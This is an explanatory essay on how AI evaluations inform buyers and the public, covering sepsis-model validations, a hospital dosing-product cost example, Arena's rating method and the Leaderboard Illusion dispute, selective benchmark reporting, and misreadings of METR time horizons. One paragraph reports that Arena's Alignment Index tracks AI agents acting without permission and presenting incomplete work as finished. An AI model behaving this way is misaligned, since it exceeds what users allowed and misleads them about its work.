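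Much of the gap between the two AUC figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. Epic's figure could be correct and still be of little use to a hospital that wanted to find the cases its staff were missing.

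In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic defends the model by saying it identified about 10% more septic patients in time than SIRS, an older, standard set of warning signs. This comparison is more useful to a buyer than an AUC alone, because many hospitals would otherwise use something like SIRS.

A randomised trial of Epic's sepsis model was more encouraging. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, to ordinary care or to care in which clinicians and pharmacists received the model's alerts. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under ordinary care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Tarabichi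 told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that a validation study measures how the model does, whereas the trial tested whether a physician does better with it.

The trial covered one emergency department for five months, and some of the benefit may have come from involving a pharmacist sooner. But it shows that a model with an unimpressive AUC can still help if staff respond well to its alerts.

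In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. This time the results were close to the vendor's own results of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The table shows how the new version performed when each site set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

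| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon, yet a larger share of its alerts were false at MetroHealth because sepsis was much rarer there. The right threshold also varied widely between sites. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

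The researchers calculated the 60% figure after excluding patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that period if no blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching only about 42% of the total.

### When the higher score is the worse purchase

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two products that suggest doses for a pharmacist to approve. It draws a random sample of 2,000 cases from last year's records, leaves the incomplete notes as they are, and asks two pharmacists to agree on the right dose for each. Product A gets 92% right and product B gets 88%. But A makes 30 serious errors, meaning doses at least ten times too high or too low, while B makes four.

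The hospital then compares both products with its current practice. Pharmacists now take six minutes to calculate a dose, which costs $1 a minute, and 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 doses reach a patient. With either product, a pharmacist would spend two minutes checking each proposal and six more correcting each wrong one. The hospital assumes that pharmacists would catch 90% of the serious errors, and it estimates that each serious error that reaches a patient costs $5,000. Both vendors charge 50 cents a dose.

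| Per 1,000 doses | Current practice | Product A (92% correct) | Product B (88% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' time | $6,000 | $2,480 | $2,720 |
| Vendor's fee | None | $500 | $500 |
| Serious errors that reach patients | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of those errors | $2,500 | $7,500 | $1,000 |
| Total | $8,500 | $10,480 | $4,220 |

Product A has the higher score, but buying it would be worse than buying nothing. B's advantage over A doesn't depend much on the $5,000 estimate for the cost of a serious error. Compared with B, A saves $240 of pharmacists' time per 1,000 doses but lets through 1.3 more serious errors, so A is the better purchase only if a serious error costs less than about $185.

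The case for B is less certain than the table suggests. With four serious errors in 2,000 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. At 0.5%, about as many serious errors would reach patients as now, although the total cost would still be only about $5,800. The assumption that pharmacists catch 90% of serious errors is a bigger worry, because the hospital can't check it using old records. If pharmacists came to trust B and caught only half of its serious errors, one per 1,000 doses would reach a patient, which is twice the current rate. The total cost would also rise to $8,220, leaving almost no savings.

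The hospital therefore needs a pilot. Patel and colleagues recommend starting with a silent run, in which the product generates results that clinicians don't see. This would show whether it reads the hospital's records correctly. The hospital could then randomly choose which shifts use the product, and compare how long pharmacists take and how often they correct a dose. To measure how many serious errors pharmacists catch, it could plant some in a training exercise.

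Even a large pilot probably couldn't show whether fewer patients come to harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 serious errors per 1,000 doses, the hospital would need about 94,000 doses with the product and another 94,000 without it. The hospital therefore has to rely partly on the indirect measures.

The hospital should keep checking the model after launch, because the vendor may change the model and the hospital's patients may change. Pharmacists are expected to correct about 12% of B's proposals. If the figure rises to 18%, or falls to 4%, which could mean they have stopped checking carefully, the hospital should find out why. It can also rerun some of its 2,000 cases, several times each, whenever the vendor updates the product. Before launch, it should decide what result would make it switch the product off.

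### From faster tasks to better results

A product can speed up a task without doing much for the organisation's results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied this in software development by combining Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers with their public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately.

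Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases (finished versions packaged for users). In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute much of this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before.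 If the human effort stays fixed, then even an unlimited supply of code can multiply that stage's output by no more than

(1 − θ)^(−1/3).

If θ is 0.5, the limit is about 1.26, a gain of 26%. A company in that position might gain more from speeding up its reviews than from buying a better coding model.

The study has important limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because they were about to start a busy period. The researchers found no difference in activity trends before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They could judge software quality only indirectly, and their data don't cover the internal software that many companies buy coding tools to write.

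Randomised trials avoid the problem of people choosing when to adopt. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those given an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, although the plausible range for the increase is about 6% to 46%. Completed tasks are only an indirect measure of revenue or customer satisfaction. Demirer and colleagues also cite a trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive.

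Different tools, workers and tasks could explain these opposite results, so a buyer shouldn't expect to match either figure. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies, mostly randomised trials, of how AI affects people's performance. The experts said that models can change during a study, that people in the comparison group may use AI elsewhere, and that users' skill with AI keeps changing. A customer running a pilot will face the same problems, but can at least ask the vendor to keep one version of the product available until the pilot ends.

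### Benchmarks built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks test models on the kind of work people are paid to do, which should make them more relevant to buyers. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the result might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a report. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. When OpenAI published the benchmark in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that the highest rate of wins and ties was 70.9% by December 2025.

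*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16% (15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, 16.1% according to The Decoder). Anthropic has released newer models since then.

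In late 2025, the best model came close to matching professionals on GDPval, a test of paid work, but the best system failed almost every project in another such test, by Mazeika and colleagues. They explain that GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web research, while their projects involve more design, audio and video. Buyers should therefore look at results for the kind of work they need done, because the type of work can matter far more than the choice between two leading models.

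Both benchmarks leave out things that make real jobs difficult. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, and scores fall when the prompt includes less. It also excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or handling personal data. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require human interaction. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

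A pass rate also leaves out the cost of checking which work has passed. Suppose a company pays freelancers $200 for each project, an AI attempt costs almost nothing, and staff spend $40 checking each result. If 16% of the AI's attempts meet a professional standard, trying the AI first on 100 projects saves $3,200 in freelancers' fees but costs $4,000 in checking. The company would lose about $800. It would break even at a pass rate of 20%. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed a similar arrangement for GDPval, in which an expert tries the model first and does the task if the result isn't good enough. They found that this could save time and money, partly because the models had much higher success rates on those tasks.

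Current GDPval rankings are less informative for this purpose. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how often any of them matches a professional. If they follow the usual scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. Price, speed or compatibility with the buyer's software could easily outweigh that. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns (steps) per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Each turn takes time and usually costs money.

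### Buyers who cannot run their own tests

The hospital in the example could spare pharmacists to check 2,000 cases. A small clinic might manage 50, and product A would have a 47% chance of making no serious errors in them, so the clinic could easily buy the dangerous product even after an honest and careful test.

Expert grading also takes a lot of professional time. For GDPval, OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons on each of 220 tasks for every model, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. If graders made each comparison separately, they spent about 2,000 hours per model. Tuning a product to local conditions can require more data than testing it. Epic recommends tuning its second sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, which would take a hospital with 10,000 visits a year three and a half years to collect.

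For buyers like these, a good shared test is often better than a poor local one. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a service called FRAME that would spare each organisation from building its own test. Large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they used, adapted or gave up on them. FRAME would then turn the results into indicators that buyers could compare. Schwartz and Waters are promoting their own project, which is still under development, but the economic argument is sound. If 100 clinics share one large study, each can pay far less than it would for a small study of its own, and the shared study can detect rare errors that no clinic would find alone.

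The average result of a shared test can hide large local differences. Patel and colleagues combined studies of Epic's first sepsis model and got an AUC of 0.65, but the results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within one group of nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives an even wider range for external validations, from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. A clinic should therefore look for results from places like itself, and use its few local cases to check what a shared test can't cover, such as whether the product reads the clinic's records correctly. Similar buyers could also run the same test and combine the results, as the four health systems that tested Epic's second version did without sharing patient data.

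Public bodies may have to test AI systems even if they don't think it worthwhile. Ho and colleagues describe purchasing laws and guidance that sometimes require this of US federal agencies. How much this protects the public depends on what each agency accepts as a test. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues note that benchmarks often inform minimum performance requirements but rarely define adequate performance for a particular setting. If the hospital in the example had asked vendors only for a score of at least 90%, it would have rejected product B and bought product A. A public buyer could instead publish which types of error it will count and how it will weight them, then test every bidder's product on the same private sample of its own cases. The contract could require a silent run before launch, and could require the vendor to give notice before changing the model so that the agency has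 time to repeat the test.

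## What do leaderboards and published scores tell the public?

Most people can't run a pilot or test a product on 2,000 of their own cases, so they learn how good a model is from scores that others publish. What they want from those scores varies. Someone choosing a chatbot wants to know which affordable one will help most with letters, homework or code. A journalist wants to check a company's claim that its new model is the best in the world. An investor wants to know whether the company is gaining on its rivals. The software developer Willison (2025) pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment by the scores on one leaderboard.

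A ranking is of some use to all three, but it doesn't show what models can do in absolute terms. A voter needs to know that when wondering whether AI could take over their job or whether the government should restrict it.

### Why public tests are easy to train for

A public test has to be simple, because few readers will study its method. A newspaper can put a rank or a percentage in a headline, but not a result with several conditions. The test should also be reproducible, because readers can't check a company's figure themselves. If the questions and scoring rule are public, a university group or a competitor can repeat the test and object if the result is different. Someone independent of the company should also run the test, because the company gains customers and investors from a high score.

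Publishing a test's questions helps others reproduce the scores, but it also makes the test easier to game. The questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and a company can train on thousands of similar ones. Keeping the questions secret makes both harder, but then the public has to trust whoever holds them. Some leaderboards have no fixed set of questions and instead collect new ones from their users every day.

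### How votes become ratings

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later known as LMArena. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By June 2026, Arena's main text ranking had 6,820,793 votes on 366 models (Arena, 2026).

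Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that model i beats model j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Arena's software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A has three times the strength of B, and B has three times the strength of C. A should then beat B in 75% of their contests and beat C in 90%, even if voters have never compared A and C directly.

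The published rating is the strength on a logarithmic scale. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by D points has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In September 2026, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1506 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash a rating of 1475. The 31-point gap gives Claude Fable 5 an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−31/400)), or about 54%, so visitors would prefer GLM-5.3 Flash's answer about 46 times in 100, ignoring ties. Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at $40 per million tokens and GLM-5.3 Flash at $0.21, so a person who writes a few emails a week might reasonably choose the lower-rated model.

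Ranks exaggerate small differences in rating. On the June leaderboard, a model from the company Moonshot ranked 31st with a rating of 1462, give or take 5 points. Even that small margin meant its true rank could have been anywhere from 23rd to 43rd.

### What a vote measures

A vote records which of two answers one visitor preferred. This is close to what someone choosing a chatbot for everyday conversation wants to know, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the answers are correct. A visitor who asked one of the questions from the dose test would probably not know the right dose, and might vote for an answer that gave the wrong dose but explained it more clearly.

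Votes are also a poor measure of rare errors. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 questions, and voters notice every time and vote against it. Its win rate would fall by no more than 0.1 percentage points, which equals less than one rating point against an equal opponent.

Arena's visitors aren't a representative sample of the public either. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that software developers are overrepresented among them. A published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. At the time of the study, Arena also limited questions to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most questions about long documents.

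Factors unrelated to an answer's quality can influence votes. In March 2026, Arena began an experiment that turned some ordinary chats into contests between models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that, in these contests, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from a model from the same company. Arena now adjusts the ratings for both effects.

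Arena has also started measuring problems that users may miss. Its Alignment Index, launched in October, covers failures by AI agents, such as acting without permission or presenting incomplete work as finished. At first the index relied on users to object to these failures. In November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, Arena instead had AI judges from several laboratories review whole sessions. Measured failure rates generally rose, although the ranking stayed much the same. Arena had also redefined some categories, so problems that users had missed explain only part of the rise.

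### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Singh and colleagues examined about two million contests and 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They objected mainly to private testing, in which companies could enter several unnamed versions of a model, see how each one did, and release only the version they liked best. The scores of the others never appeared on the leaderboard.

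To find these hidden entries, the researchers collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had built them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models can give the wrong answer about who built them. They also don't show what Meta normally does, because it was preparing for a major release, Llama 4, during those months.

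Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena that it had customised to appeal to voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer, as well as a later podcast in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. The high score that readers saw in April 2025 was therefore for a model they couldn't download.

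The second complaint was that companies whose models appear in more contests learn more about what voters ask, because a company can keep the questions its models answer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. Of the questions that reached the researchers' own models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

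To see how much this data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model. When none of the training examples came from Arena, the model won 23.5% of its contests against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. When 70% came from Arena, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the Arena data had improved its answers to Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

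The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking because the questions change over time. Russian questions, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but stopped appearing before the increase keeps a rating based mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four models and changing questions, removing one model halfway through altered the ranking of all four.

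Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena and competes with the companies the study criticised. Koyejo was also a co-author.

### Why the best of many tries looks too good

Private testing can raise a score even when every version is equally good, just as the best of 20 equal checkpoints looked better than it was on the dose test. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, each with a true rating of 1200. Each copy receives a limited number of votes, so its measured rating varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

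| Copies tested | Average of the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |

A company that published the best of 27 would gain about 20 points without improving anything.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Chance alone could barely produce that 38-point gap, so part of it was probably a real difference in how much people liked the answers.

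New votes shrink the part of the advantage that comes from chance. If the winning copy in the example received as many votes after its release as it had before, its average advantage would fall from 20 points to 10. With nine times as many new votes, it would fall to 2. New votes would not remove a real difference between versions. If there is one, the company has found the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best version for other people.

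### Arena's reply and later changes

Arena disputed much of the study. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It also said the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference in their scores was not evidence of a problem. This is correct, but readers who looked only at the ranks would still have seen one copy four or five places above the other.

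The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises scores. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions added about 50 points, though their paper elsewhere gives about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived.

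Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from chance alone. On the June 2026 leaderboard, a model with 8,173 votes had a margin of 7 points. With 3,000 votes, the margin would be about 12 points. The best of 50 identical copies would then gain about 13 points by chance. The simulation's larger gains require versions that really differ, and those gains would last.

Part of the dispute about data came from different definitions of an open model. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% the study reported. The study's figure counts only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models from its published figures gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger, because an AI judge rather than human voters scored the answers on ArenaHard. ArenaHard results normally match Arena's rankings closely, but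 may not for a model trained on Arena's data.

Arena has since made several changes. In September 2025 it began marking a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release. The label remains until enough new votes arrive. Arena also started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models. A company that offers a model on the site shortly before its release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

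But Arena hasn't adopted the study's most important recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested. Companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw one before its rating settles. The study also proposed a published limit on how many versions a company can test at once, such as three, but Arena's policy doesn't include one. Readers can now see that a score is preliminary, but not whether the company picked it from two versions or 27.

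Arena's independence also has limits. It gives companies conversations from private tests of their models to help improve those models, and it now addresses its announcements to "our customers" as well as its community.

### Which benchmarks companies choose to publish

A company announcing a model chooses which results to publish. If two equally good models each win on 20 of 40 benchmarks, each company can publish ten wins and no losses, and every figure will be accurate.

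*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied these choices in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements for 112 of the models mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared with just one model. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in less than half of the announcements.

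Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others used it as evidence of "reasoning", and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers created or helped create at least 36 of the benchmarks, then used them to test their own models. None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias or safety, which companies usually cover in their system cards.

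Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements to tell a story of progress, and that this serves market positioning more than scientific comparison. The inconsistent labels are good evidence for this. The 63.2% figure is weaker evidence, because a benchmark might appear only once for an innocent reason, such as being new or testing something that only one company's model does. The figure also counts benchmarks, not announcements. The same study found that 74.5% of announcements included at least one of five widely used tests of general knowledge, so readers can often make some comparison.

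The researchers did not ask companies why they chose particular tests. They also left out system cards and technical papers, where some of the missing results may have appeared. But most of the public will read the announcement rather than the system card.

Errors in a benchmark don't seem to discourage companies from using it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

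### Do the names of benchmarks match what they measure?

A reader who sees "reasoning: 85%" will assume that somebody has worked out what reasoning is and how to test it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a team of 29 experts checked how often this is true by reviewing 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators said it did, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

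Bean and colleagues use AIME, the competition that companies mentioned most often in 2025, to show how a convenient source of questions can mislead. Contestants can't use calculators, so problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, with agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what would be expected by chance. But the review shows that readers can't assume a benchmark has passed validity checks just because a leading conference accepted it.

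*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for by comparing the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are different abilities, the rankings on two reasoning tests should be more similar to each other than to the rankings on a knowledge test. But rankings on tests of different abilities were often about as similar as rankings on tests of the same ability. A company that reports leading scores in reasoning, knowledge and comprehension may therefore be showing the public much the same result three times.

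Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because tests that shared a label, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. One score from BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes, correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models, so a reader could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

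Capability tests may agree partly because the models in this study ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to do better at everything. The abilities might be easier to tell apart among the few leading models that most people choose between.

### When models outgrow a test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If two models score 97% and 98% on the 200 dose questions, they differ by two answers. Mistakes in the answer key cause saturation sooner. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 95%, and one that scores higher may have memorised the mistakes.

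Companies respond by moving to newer tests. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were no more than about three years old. Newer tests keep the scores informative for a while, but they make it harder for the public to compare a new model with an old one, because the two may have no test in common.

Arena's ratings have no maximum score, but its tests can still become too easy. In November 2026 it retired a measure of how often AI agents tried to use tools that didn't exist, because leading models now rarely do so. A year earlier it had introduced a ranking based on the 5.5% of questions that required the most expertise, which separated the models more clearly. That ranking is more useful to specialists than to people who want help with everyday tasks.

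### The case for public benchmarks

Without public benchmarks, people would have to rely on companies' demonstrations and advertising, which are even more selective. A shared test at least puts the same questions to competing models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that is otherwise critical of how people use these tests, notes that they are also cheap. Singh and colleagues, who criticise Arena, said in a presentation of their study that large-scale testing by users can provide a valuable signal if the organisers do it properly.

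Public tests also let outsiders check the scores that companies report. Reiter (2025) describes how a researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, and got much lower scores than the company had reported. OpenAI had changed the way it ran the test. Reiter thinks the change might have been defensible but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

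Anyone can use public scores to follow AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's general capability, so a single saturated or unusual test has less influence on the result. It leaves out systems that developers had tuned heavily for one benchmark, because those scores would have overstated the models' general capability. The combined record is a better guide to the overall pace of progress than any one leaderboard, but a voter still can't learn from it which jobs a model could do.

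## What goes wrong when one audience borrows another's results?

Koyejo calls it "migration" when people use a result made for one decision to inform another. The original figure may be accurate, and the mistake is in the inference people draw from it, usually after dropping a condition that the designers had attached.

### A comparison read as a forecast

METR's time horizon may be the most widely borrowed result in AI evaluation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as a way to compare models released years apart. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent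 is expected to succeed half the time.

To find it, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a human needs and h is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The paper found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes. The last figure only illustrates the shape of the curve, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability.

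One of the paper's main authors later listed common misreadings in a note for METR (2026). Together with METR's own explanation of the measure, it sets several limits:

- The horizon isn't how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.
- It is imprecise. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
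- It applies to certain kinds of work. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- The human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.
- Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

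The choice of curve matters too. According to METR (2026), reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR still stands by the long-run trend of horizons doubling every six or seven months. Errors that affect every model in the same way hardly change that trend, even when they make the individual figures unreliable.

### How the conditions dropped out

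The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), a White House report, used the trend as an indicator of AI progress. Its chart title specifies software engineering tasks and a 50% success rate, but the text beside the chart omits both details. The text says that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months for six years, and concludes that AI can handle increasingly big projects without help. The same passage also warns that agents can't yet carry out substantial projects by themselves.

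AI News, a trade publication, then repeated the sentence about doubling from the report's text without "software" or "50%". Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) went further, saying that according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

Doubling an AI system's time horizon doesn't mean it is twice as good. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

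As soon as the paper appeared, social media posts applied its findings to tasks in general, a claim the paper never made, as Marcus points out in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a separate criticism, arguing that the measurements themselves are poor because the software tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample. If this is right, the results would mislead even readers who remembered every condition attached to them.

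Stating the conditions behind a borrowed result takes little space. In a note, the Federal Reserve (2026) reprints METR's estimates with a short definition that includes the 50% success rate. It also says that it left out the confidence intervals, so readers who want them know to look for them.

### From a trend to a century of work

Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay for company founders, extended the trend much further. It predicted that agents would "work reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take an expert a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century.

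The prediction roughly follows from assuming a 30-minute horizon in early 2026 that doubles every seven months. That starting point is far below METR's 50% estimate for Opus 4.5, so Sequoia was probably using the 80% horizon. Even so, most employers would not consider a worker reliable if they failed one task in five. The prediction also went far beyond METR's tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours as of March 2026. A century of work at 2,000 hours a year is 200,000 hours, more than 6,000 times as long.

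One of Sequoia's examples of a century of work is reading every customer support ticket ever filed. This is closer to METR's 1,000 separate mathematics problems than to one long task, since a company could divide the tickets among thousands of agents today. The results would depend on how well an agent handles a single ticket, and the time horizon is little help in predicting that.

The chart has influenced people with a lot of money. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising. It is hard to say whether misreading the chart has cost anyone money, because companies had other reasons to invest and some of the investments may pay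 off.

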